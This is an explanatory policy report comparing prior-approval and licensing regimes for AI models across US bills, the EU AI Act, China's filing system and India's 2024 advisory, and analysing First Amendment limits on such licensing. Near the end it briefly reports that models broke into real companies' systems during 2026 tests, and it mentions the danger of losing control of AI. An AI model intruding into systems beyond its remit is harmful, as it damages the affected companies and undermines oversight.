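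David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry, or its largest firms, steering regulation to its own benefit. The worry is plausible because Anthropic can afford evaluators, auditors and lawyers more easily than a new company can, and its experts would have a large influence on any technical standard.

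The charge of regulatory capture fits some proposals better than others. A 60-day wait before using a much stronger model internally would burden the leading developers most, since they are the ones with such models, and would give their rivals more time to catch up. The most expensive duties in the July FRONTIER Act apply only to companies with over $5 billion in revenue. A licensing requirement for every advanced model is more exposed to capture, because a newcomer would need permission from an agency whose standards its competitors had helped to shape.

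Auditors can also be captured. Probably fewer than a dozen companies would be large enough to need a licensed verifier under the July bill, so a verifier that lost one client could lose much of its income. The sponsors apparently saw this risk, since the bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry.

In his complaint about Anthropic's draft, Hashim in effect accuses the company of capture in the other direction, using its influence to get a weak law that would forestall a stronger one. An AI company could benefit from a weak law or a strong one, so its support for a bill is little evidence of whether the bill is good. More useful questions are who has to comply, who writes the standard, and whether a company that officials turn down can get a quick and fair hearing.

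| Proposal or law | Status in early December 2026 | Required before release | Can an official stop a model? | Prior approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate December 3 | Government approval, with private testing | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2 | Testing by government evaluators against federal standards | Yes, by blocking release or by emergency order | Probably, if release must wait for the result |
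| FRONTIER Act, July version | In House committee, lapses January 3, 2027 | A transparency report, which can appear at launch | Yes, by emergency order for 45 days, then 90, renewable | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary released November 19 | No binding federal safety standards; private verifiers | Yes | Probably not |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 | Not enacted, lapses January 3, 2027 | Participation in Energy Department testing | Not because of a bad result, but demands for information could cause delay | No on its face, but close |
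| Mandatory CAISI testing with a deadline | Policy proposal | Testing until it ends or the deadline passes | No | No |
| Amodei's proposals | Outline for legislation | Risk assessment and outside testing | Yes, by blocking risky training | Not for release; possibly for training |
| California SB 53 | In force | A published report, which can appear at launch | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Disclosure and, for the largest developers, a filing with the state | No | No |
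| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Disclosure under a safety framework | No | No |

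## Prior authorization in the European Union, China and India

EU law defines prior approval in general terms, calling it an authorization scheme, and has banned such schemes for online services since 2000. The ban binds member states but not the EU's own legislature, whose rules for releasing AI models mostly don't require approval. China requires what its regulators call filing for public chatbots, and in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before launching. In March 2024, India asked companies to get government permission before release, but it dropped the idea two weeks later.

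### What EU law counts as authorization

Article 4(6) of the European Union's 2006 Services Directive defines an authorization scheme as any procedure under which a service provider is "in effect required to take steps" to obtain a decision from a competent authority about starting or carrying on a service. The decision can be formal or implied.

Critics of the informal US reviews could rely on the words "in effect". A European judge could ask whether OpenAI was free in practice to launch GPT-5.6 without the government's agreement.

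An implied decision is one that an authority makes by staying silent, as the US Attorney General could under the Voting Rights Act. According to the directive's recitals, silence past the deadline should normally count as approval. A state may treat silence as refusal if it has a good enough reason, but the provider must then be able to challenge that refusal in court. The US Administrative Procedure Act sets no default for silence.

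"Competent authority" in the EU definition also includes professional bodies that collectively regulate access to a service, whereas Section 3(c) of Trump's order covers only "governmental" requirements. A simple duty to notify falls outside the EU definition because the provider isn't waiting for a decision.

The EU Services Directive allows an authorization scheme only if it doesn't discriminate, an overriding public interest justifies it, and no milder measure would be enough. The directive's example of a milder measure that isn't enough is an inspection afterwards that would come too late to be "genuinely effective". A license would meet the last condition more easily for published weights than for hosted models.

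The directive also requires approval criteria to be clear, objective and public in advance. A secret threshold, like the one in Order 14409, would fail that requirement, though a government would surely reply that the directive does not cover national security.

### The ban for online services

Another EU law can still forbid an authorization scheme that the Services Directive allows. For online services, Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive 2000/31/EC* (2000), usually called the E-Commerce Directive, bars member states from subjecting providers to "prior authorisation or any other requirement having equivalent effect".

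The directive's ban on prior authorization protects "information society services", meaning those normally provided for payment, at a distance, electronically and at the user's request. A hosted chatbot sold by subscription clearly meets this definition. The ban's application to a developer that posts weights for anyone to download for free is less certain, because the developer may not be selling a service to anybody.

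"Equivalent effect" should cover the usual forms of disguised authorization, such as a register that officials can refuse to add a provider to. It probably doesn't cover notification, because the directive's definitions list authorization and notification as separate kinds of requirement, and Article 4 forbids only authorization.

A member state can still restrict a particular service from another member state once the service is available, if it harms or seriously threatens an interest such as public security, public health or consumer protection. The restriction must be proportionate. The state must first ask the provider's home country to act, and must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, what it intends to do. In an urgent case it may act first and explain afterwards. These rules require more procedure than the US Commerce Department followed in June 2026.

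### The taxi app in Bucharest

The leading case on the exception to the ban concerns Star Taxi App, a company that ran a smartphone app in Bucharest listing available taxi drivers. Customers chose a driver and paid the driver directly. In December 2017 the city council extended an existing prior authorization requirement for taxi dispatchers to cover apps. The company was fined 4,500 lei (about €929) and sued to annul the council's decision. The Romanian court asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the directives.

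In its *Judgment in Case C-62/19* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union first held that the app was an information society service. Passengers used it for free, but drivers paid a monthly subscription, which was enough to count as payment for the service. The app was also not merely part of a transport service, because the company didn't select the drivers, set or collect the fares, or control the quality of the cars.

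Star Taxi App still didn't win under the E-Commerce Directive. Article 4(2) exempts authorization schemes that are "not specifically and exclusively targeted" at online services, and the Bucharest rule applied to every dispatcher, whether customers booked by telephone or through an app. The remaining question was whether the scheme met the conditions of the Services Directive, and the Court left that to the Romanian judges. It strongly suggested, however, that a city can't justify a scheme whose requirements are technologically unsuited to the service, such as making an app company own radio equipment.

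Article 4 would generally forbid Spain from requiring approval for every new chatbot, because the requirement would target an online service. But Spain could require a license from anyone who gives tax advice, whether in an office or through a chatbot, if the scheme met the Services Directive's conditions. A government might therefore be able to cover some chatbots by drafting a requirement broadly. A frontier model has no obvious offline equivalent, however, so a general license for frontier models would be hard to present as a rule about something other than online services.

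### Whom the ban binds

Article 4 is addressed to the member states, which for this purpose include cities such as Bucharest, and not to the EU's own legislature, the European Parliament and the Council (which represents national governments).

The European Parliament and the Council could create a license for AI models despite the E-Commerce Directive, because it is ordinary legislation that they can amend or depart from in a later act. In 2022 they replaced its articles on the liability of internet intermediaries with new rules in the Digital Services Act. The Services Directive is even less of an obstacle, because its Article 3 lets other EU acts on specific sectors prevail over it.

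The EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights rank above EU legislation and limit what the legislature can enact. In July 2026, the Parliament and the Council banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. They explained in the recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) why the ban was a proportionate interference with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. A licensing requirement for all frontier models would need the same kind of justification, which would be harder to give because the requirement would also hold back harmless models.

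### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 did not create a license for models. It treats general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 or Claude, separately from AI systems. A system is a product that uses AI, like software that ranks job applicants.

Developers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of the most capable models, classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", have additional duties. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

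A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that a model will meet it. For example, a developer that realizes on March 1, 2027 that a planned training run will meet the condition must notify the Commission by March 15, probably months before there is anything to release. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, as the European Commission's *Article 52* allows, the model stays in the stricter group, but the developer can still release it. The procedure does not require the developer to wait for a reply before release.

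The stricter duties continue for as long as the model is available. Activemind.legal's *Article 55* lists them as testing the model (including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave), assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. A developer that released a model without testing it would be breaking the law. But the developer decides for itself when it has done enough testing, and the Commission checks later.

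These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model for its own evaluation, require developers to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as its first choice and says it expects to use the stronger powers where talking is not enough.

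The Commission's strongest power is in Article 93, which allows it to "request" that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Despite the word "request", the act allows fines for developers that don't comply.

The threshold for requesting a recall is oddly low. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission needs only to find a recall "necessary and appropriate", whereas to request measures that reduce a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer would argue that a recall, as the harsher measure, needs at least as much evidence. EU judges would probably agree, since they require every measure to be proportionate.

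These EU rules combine notification with a power to stop a release. They are not prior approval under the four-part test, because release is lawful by default. However, the Commission often learns of a model well before launch and could in principle ask for a restriction at once. If it did so routinely, developers would start waiting for a sign that it did not object, and the EU would have the same argument about de facto licensing as the United States. The rules do not impose a waiting period that would force developers to hold back a release.

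### High-risk systems and outside assessors

The AI Act comes closer to prior approval for high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit decisions, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or as a safety component in certain regulated products. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements.

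For most of the listed uses, the provider self-certifies, however extensive the documentation. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for seven of the eight categories on the main list. For example, a company selling software that ranks job applicants checks its own product, declares that it complies and enters it in an EU database.

The eighth category is biometrics, such as systems that recognize faces at a distance or infer emotions. A provider of these systems can assess itself only if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, which is an assessment organization, usually a private company, that a member state has designated. The provider first submits an application, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, and it can't sell the system until the body issues a certificate.

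Whether that is prior approval depends on how official the assessor is. A private body that reaches its own decision falls just outside the four-part test. In two situations the decision belongs to the authorities:

- If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the biometric system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.
- If the provider also made the general-purpose model underneath the system, or the system is part of a very large online platform, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment.

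The Parliament and the Council added the second situation in the July 2026 amendment. The provider applies to the Commission and pays for the assessment, which notified bodies will carry out on the Commission's behalf. If Google wanted to sell an emotion-recognition system built on Gemini and had not fully applied the standards, it would need a certificate issued on the Commission's behalf before launch. This requirement functions as a license, although the law does not call it one, and it covers very few products.

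The rule doesn't reach Gemini itself. It also excludes AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. (Cars are under a separate approval system.)

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up their authorities. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. The National Law Review warned companies not to mistake it for a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe. That warning is fair, since the amendment didn't change the duties for general-purpose models.

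A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the new date may keep selling the same type without the assessment or a certificate until it significantly changes the design. This helps a maker of factory sensors but does little for an AI company that rebuilds its product every few months. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

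The act contains one clear case of preclearance. A provider that wants to test a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market must submit a plan to the national authority. If the authority hasn't answered within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless the country's law does not recognize approval by silence, in which case the provider must wait for explicit approval.

| AI Act rule | What the developer must do first | Can an official keep the product off the market beforehand? | Prior approval? |
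|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce risks | Only by using the power to restrict or recall | No |
| Most high-risk systems, from December 2, 2027 | Assess its own system and register it | No | No, self-certification |
| Biometric systems assessed by a private notified body | Obtain a certificate | Not an official, but the body can refuse | Usually no, but close |
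| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum use, assessed by a public authority | Obtain a certificate | Yes | Yes |
| Biometric systems under the AI Office that need outside assessment | Apply to the Commission | Yes, through bodies acting for it | Yes |
| Real-world testing of a high-risk system | Submit a plan | Yes, by objecting within 30 days | Yes, for the test |

### How filing works in China

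China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that use a model only internally or laboratories that only do research.

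Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". An April 2023 draft would have imposed these duties on every public generative service. The final wording is narrower, but officials read it broadly enough to cover almost any general chatbot.

Article 17 leaves both procedures to older rules. Under a 2018 regulation, the company assesses its own security and submits a report before launch, and officials may then inspect. Under a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the company files within ten working days *after* its service starts. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to record the filing and issue a number. Incomplete papers are the only ground for refusal in that provision.

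On paper, a Chinese developer carries out a self-assessment, submits a report, launches the model and then makes a filing. If these were the only requirements, the system would be less demanding than several of the American bills.

In practice, generative AI goes through a separate and more demanding procedure, which the industry calls large-model filing. A company sends its provincial CAC office a security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials test the model and forward the file to the CAC in Beijing. The company opens the service to the public once both offices have cleared it. Baidu and several rivals opened their chatbots to the public this way on August 31, 2023, and the international press reported that China had approved them.

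The targets for the assessment come from a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025, replacing a 2024 technical document. The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those that testers draw from the set. Another set of at least 500 contains questions the model should answer, often on sensitive but permitted subjects, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of them.

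Meeting the numerical requirements isn't always enough for approval. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Chinese AI company who said its model had failed its first review for reasons that weren't very clear. The company guessed at the reasons, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, after a process lasting months.

Most serious applicants seem to get through eventually. The CAC counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, 238 of which completed the process that year. By August 2025 the total was 538. Another 263 applications had gone through a simpler registration with provincial offices, open to companies that build on a model someone else has already filed. As with voting changes in the American South, the totals don't show how many applicants gave up or how much they changed their models first.

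Large-model filing meets the four-part test. A company has to submit its model, officials can hold back the launch by not accepting the filing, and local offices have ordered companies to take down chatbots that skipped the process. However, the approval is for a service rather than a model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish weights that anyone can download, and posting weights isn't obviously the same as offering a service to the Chinese public. The duty to file or register falls on whoever uses those weights to build a public chatbot in China.

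### Why the regulator calls it filing

The CAC has a strong legal reason to avoid the word "license". China's Administrative Licensing Law, in force since July 2004, defines an administrative license as permission that an authority grants, on application and after examination, to carry on a specific activity. It then limits who may create one:

- The National People's Congress, the national legislature, and its standing committee can do so by statute.
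- If there is no statute, the State Council, which is China's cabinet, can do so by regulation, or by a decision when necessary.
- If there is neither, a local people's congress can do so for its own area. A provincial government can create a temporary license lasting up to one year.

Article 17 of the law bars all other bodies, including ministries and the CAC, from creating licenses. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, two ranks below a statute, so they can't create one. Their drafters evidently knew this, because Article 23 of the Measures says a company must obtain a license where a statute or State Council regulation requires one, which leaves the decision to bodies with the power to create licenses. Under a State Council regulation from 2000, anyone running a commercial internet information service needs a telecommunications license, so a company that charges for a chatbot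 may well need a license as well as a filing number.

The label also matters to the company. An applicant for a license has a right to published conditions, a decision within 20 working days (which the head of the authority can extend by 10), written reasons for a refusal, and an appeal to a higher authority or a court. A company waiting on a large-model filing can't count on any of these. Its position is roughly that of an American developer waiting for a go-ahead under the White House's voluntary framework, except that China openly treats its process as mandatory.

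China's State Council treats a license by another name as a license. In a January 2022 notice on the national list of licenses, its general office addressed authorities that require people to apply and get approval before carrying on an activity, but call the procedure filing, certification, designation or something similar. Under the notice, such a procedure is disguised licensing if it isn't on the list, and authorities must stop it, change how it works or find a proper legal basis for it.

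By that definition, the large-model filing looks a lot like disguised licensing. The CAC's best answer is probably that the Interim Measures carry out duties in existing cybersecurity and data statutes, which the preamble cites. But those statutes impose general security duties and don't require chatbot providers to obtain approval. The legislature's amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 1, 2026, added an article on AI that supports research and calls for better risk monitoring, but they didn't create a license.

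The argument is unlikely to have much effect on the CAC. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a higher authority should correct or cancel a license that an agency had no power to create. But Chinese courts can't annul a ministry's rules, and an AI company that needs the regulator's goodwill for its next model has little reason to start a dispute. A US agency would gain nothing by calling a license a filing, but in China doing so helps an agency exercise a power it could not openly claim and helps deprive the applicant of a deadline.

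### India's two-week permission requirement

On March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent an advisory to large online platforms. It said that anyone offering an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model to users on the Indian internet had to get the government's "explicit permission" first and label the output as possibly unreliable. It gave platforms 15 days to report what they had done to comply. The advisory came a week after a public row over an answer by Google's Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

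Read literally, this was an unusually broad prior approval requirement, because every language model makes mistakes and is therefore arguably unreliable. The ministry did not specify an application form, a standard to meet or a deadline for its own answer.

Investors and start-up founders protested at once. By March 4, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state responsible, was saying that the permission requirement was meant for significant platforms and not for start-ups, although the text contained no such limit. He also described the process as a kind of insurance for platforms against lawsuits from users.

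The ministry probably could not have enforced the requirement. It relied on the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the rules under it, which protect platforms from liability for what users post as long as the platforms take due care. The government can add conditions to that protection by making formal rules, which go before Parliament. An advisory is not a formal rule, and the act does not give the ministry a general power to license software. A platform that ignored the advisory would have risked the ministry's displeasure and a dispute over its protection from liability, but probably not a penalty just for releasing a model without permission.

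On March 15 the ministry replaced the first advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report. Platforms could offer an under-tested model if they labeled it and told users, for example in a pop-up, that its output might be unreliable.

The ministry has not returned to the idea. Its AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, rely on existing laws and voluntary measures and recommend no separate AI statute for now. Its formal rules on AI since then, which took effect in February 2026, cover labeling synthetic images, audio and video and quickly taking down unlawful material.

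## Free-speech limits on requiring approval before release

If Congress required developers to get approval before releasing AI models, they would probably challenge the law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts are far more suspicious of laws that require a license to speak than of laws that punish illegal speech afterward. The challenge would depend on whether releasing a model counts as speech, which the Supreme Court has never decided.

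### Why courts distrust a license to speak

The Printing Act of 1662 made English authors and printers submit their works to an official, who could suppress anything he found heretical, seditious or offensive. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) that this kind of licensing was the main abuse the First Amendment was meant to prevent. Lawyers call it a prior restraint when officials forbid expression before it takes place.

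The basic rules for such licenses come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland made it a crime to show any film that its censors hadn't approved. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without submitting it. The state convicted him even though it admitted that it would have licensed the film.

To convict him of obscenity, Maryland would have had to prove that the film was obscene, but the license requirement meant he had to persuade the censors before he could show it. The Court worried that censors would tend to say no, because "the censor's business is to censor", and that their decision would be final in practice if going to court took too long. In one earlier Maryland case, the first court ruling had taken four months and the final one six. Maryland's highest court had reversed the censors in every reported case.

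The Court overturned Freedman's conviction but still allowed states to license films, if they provided three safeguards:

1. The censor has to prove that the law doesn't protect the film.
2. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either issue the license or go to court. Any ban before the court rules may only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
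3. The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Two justices would have banned film censorship altogether. The safeguards nearly ended it in practice, since all but one of the states still censoring films stopped within two years, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

Freedman could challenge the whole licensing system even though he had never applied for a license. An AI developer could do the same if its release counted as speech, but with a penalty of $1 million a day, it would risk a large fine if it lost.

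### Permits that ignore what people say

Chicago required a permit for any event in its parks with more than 50 people, whether a political rally or a soccer league's game. Organizers of rallies for legalizing marijuana, who had received some permits and been refused others, argued that the city had to provide the *Freedman* safeguards. The Court unanimously disagreed in *Thomas*, because none of the 13 grounds for refusal concerned what a speaker might say.

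Such a permit system still needs effective court review and standards clear enough to guide the official. Chicago had to decide within 28 days and explain any refusal in writing.

Some licenses fall between the two cases. *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) concerned licenses for sexually oriented businesses. The lead opinion required a short deadline for the city's decision and prompt court review, but it didn't require the city to go to court to defend a refusal. For AI, which of these standards applies may matter as much as whether a model counts as speech.

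The toughest standard applies when the government tries to stop a particular publication. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge did block a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

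These cases show that a prior restraint can exist without a licensing system. If distributing a model is speech, an emergency order forbidding its further distribution is a prior restraint, even though the order doesn't require approval before release.

### Source code and the encryption cases

The closest precedents for AI come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him he needed an export license for the program, and at first even for his academic paper about it.

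The Commerce Department later took over the rules, which treated posting encryption code on the internet as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from getting it. The department had to decide on an application within 90 days or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant couldn't challenge a refusal in court.

Two of the three judges in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) held that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. They reasoned that people write source code for others to read, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code also makes a computer do things. The majority rejected the idea that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes the First Amendment's protection. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented,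 reasoning that most people who want encryption code want to use it, not read it.

The majority kept its ruling narrow. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote, "We do not hold that all software is expressive." The panel also left open whether the Constitution protects object code, the form of software that a machine runs.

*Bernstein*, often cited for the idea that code is speech, isn't binding law. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion on September 30, 1999, after a majority of its active judges voted to rehear the case. The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the Commerce Department stopped requiring a license to post encryption source code publicly and instead required people to notify the department of where they had posted it. A judge dismissed what was left of Bernstein's suit in 2003.

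The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law, though it settled less. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online. The government required a license to export the software but not his printed textbook. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code as a way of exchanging ideas about programming, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. It then sent the case back because the export rules had changed. Camp's *Code as Speech* describes a third case, *Karn v. Department of State*, that also went back to the lower court after a change in the law. None of the three cases produced a lasting appellate ruling on whether the government could require a license for encryption software.

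Later courts have mostly agreed that source code can be speech but have still upheld restrictions on it. In 2001, for example, the Second Circuit upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary. Most laws aimed at the content of speech fail because they face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a close fit between the law and that interest.

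Requiring a license to publish an AI model's training code would therefore raise a serious First Amendment question. Most proposals on frontier models, however, concern the finished model, whose weights are much less like Snuffle.

### Are published weights speech?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model but not its weights. Engineers write the algorithms in languages such as Python and discuss them with each other. They don't discuss a model's trillions of parameters individually, and those parameters serve as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code and cite *Bernstein* for the view that object code isn't speech, but the panel in that case didn't go that far.

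Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, make the same case more bluntly, arguing that no human writes or can read the weights. They rely on the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which requires that someone meant to convey a particular message and that the audience would probably understand it. In their view, weights generally don't express anything, so a safety law regulates them for what they do.

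Paradis (2024) makes the strongest case on the other side in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He almost reverses Mark and Scher's conclusion, arguing that algorithms are mostly instructions, which courts protect less, while a language model's weights are data that represent a huge body of speech.

Paradis starts with the people who choose the training data. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated compiling and presenting other people's speech as expressive, even when a platform uses algorithms to do it. Paradis sees no principled reason to withdraw First Amendment protection when a developer encodes its selection in a model. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, so the developer's choices convey a point of view.

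Paradis also has a good answer to the objection that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a CD either, yet the First Amendment protects the music on it. He accepts that a model compresses its sources far more heavily than a CD does and doesn't convey a single clear idea, but he finds nothing in the Court's decisions that makes either difference decisive.

The comparison with *Moody* is weaker. A social media platform shows its users the posts it has selected, while someone who downloads a model gets a tool that writes new text, and usually can't recover the data it was trained on. The Fox News example would be a strong argument against a law that restricted models for their political slant, but it matters much less if officials only test whether a model can break into a power company's network.

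Researchers who publish a small model with a paper, so that others can check the results, may have a stronger free-speech claim than a large company. The *Bernstein* majority valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test the author's ideas. Published weights similarly let other scientists test a paper's results. A law that covered only models trained with a large amount of computing power would exempt most academic models, which would make it easier to defend.

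Salib and colleagues probably have the better argument when the model is a frontier model and the rule is limited to dangerous capabilities. But the question is open enough that a legislature shouldn't write a law that depends on the answer. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Including them would be prudent, because without them, courts that decided weights were speech might strike down the whole system after the government had spent years building it. However, the protections would give officials less time to decide and require them to defend their refusals in court.

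### Outputs and hosted access

A developer can make a separate argument based on what a model writes. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what answers AI may give. Salib, writing on his own, argues that an AI's answer isn't the user's speech, any more than another person's answer would be. He argues that it isn't the developer's speech either, just as a child's speech isn't her parents'.

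The rights of listeners may matter more than whether anyone counts as the speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, though the foreign government that sent it had no First Amendment rights of its own. Mark and Scher also think that a person who uses a model to write something keeps First Amendment protection for their own speech. Even Salib accepts that the First Amendment applies, though less strictly, to rules about listening and tools for speech. Courts have barely begun to address the issue. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

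Officials usually test a model by reading what it writes, so a licensing decision can depend on the model's outputs. If they refuse approval because the model criticizes the president, almost anyone would call the license censorship. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, sees a First Amendment problem in regulating the contents of the documents that set a model's values. Refusing approval because a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon is much easier to defend, but Mark and Scher warn that a court could still call the test content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

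Mark and Scher think the government could win even then. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison is stronger for biological weapons than for the danger of people losing control of an AI system, which they admit some judges may find too abstract.

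If a developer hosts its model without publishing the weights, its free-speech claim rests mainly on the model's outputs and its users' rights. Mark and Scher would treat an approval requirement the same way for hosted access and published weights. They call it an "administrative prior restraint", a licensing requirement that courts can uphold if it has proper safeguards. But officials can have a hosted model switched off later, so a judge who asked whether the law burdened more speech than necessary might well uphold a licensing requirement for published weights and reject the same requirement for hosted access.

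### Testing a 90-day approval rule

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to publish the weights of a frontier model without approval from the Commerce Department, which has 90 days to decide. The developer must show that the model wouldn't seriously help anyone carry out a mass-casualty attack, and can bring an ordinary lawsuit if the department refuses. A developer submits its model on March 1, 2027, so the department's deadline is May 30. Assume a court treats publishing weights as speech and applies *Freedman* in full.

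**Burden of proof.** The rule fails this requirement because the developer has to prove its model is safe. Mark and Scher's proposal has the same problem. They say a license needs safeguards, including a burden on the government to justify a refusal, yet they want companies to demonstrate safety before approval. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to approve any model it couldn't prove dangerous, but that would give up much of what supporters of licensing want.

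**The government must grant a license or go to court within a short deadline.** Ninety days is probably too long. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days of administrative steps before the city went to court. But the government could fairly answer that testing a frontier model takes longer than watching a film, and *Freedman* lets the time limits vary with the industry. *Bernstein* doesn't settle whether 90 days is too long. The 90-day limit in that case failed because officials could avoid it by referring the application to the president.

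The rule would fail this safeguard even with a shorter deadline. If the department refuses on May 30, the ban continues and the developer has to sue. The rule also doesn't specify what happens if the department misses its deadline.

**A prompt court decision.** This fails too, because an ordinary lawsuit has no deadline and could easily take a year.

In 1971, the Supreme Court accepted a timetable for obscene material seized by customs officers that gave the government 14 days to go to court and the trial court 60 more days to decide. Congress could adopt the same timetable for AI models. The department would then have until March 15 to approve the model or sue, and the court would have until May 14 to rule, 16 days before the original rule's deadline for an official to answer.

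Two weeks is very little time to test a frontier model. *Freedman* suggests letting distributors submit films well before they open, and a developer could similarly submit a model that is nearly finished. The harder problem would be getting a sound ruling in 60 days from a judge who had to weigh classified evidence about hacking or biology.

The rule would do better if the court applied one of the lighter standards:

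| Requirement | *Freedman* | *FW/PBS* | *Thomas* | Does the 90-day rule meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear standards for refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the department defines "seriously help" |
| Short, fixed deadline for officials | Yes | Yes | Not strictly | Doubtful |
| Government must go to court and prove its case | Yes | No | No | No |
| Court review | Prompt final decision | Prompt, but ordinary procedures are usually enough | Effective review | Enough for *Thomas*, probably for *FW/PBS*, not for *Freedman* |

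The government would argue that *Thomas* applies because the rule regulates a dangerous capability, not a message. That argument is reasonable, but Chicago's permit requirement covered every large gathering in a park, while this rule would cover only the publication of models. A secret threshold like the one in Order 14409 would be hard to defend even under *Thomas*, because neither the developer nor a judge could easily tell whether an official had applied it fairly.

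Good procedures wouldn't be enough if the rule restricted too much protected speech. Maryland's censors could cite obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. Dangerous model weights don't fall into a similar unprotected category, so the government would also have to satisfy strict or intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The government has more evidence now, because models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, but it would still have to show that the models its rule covers pose that danger.

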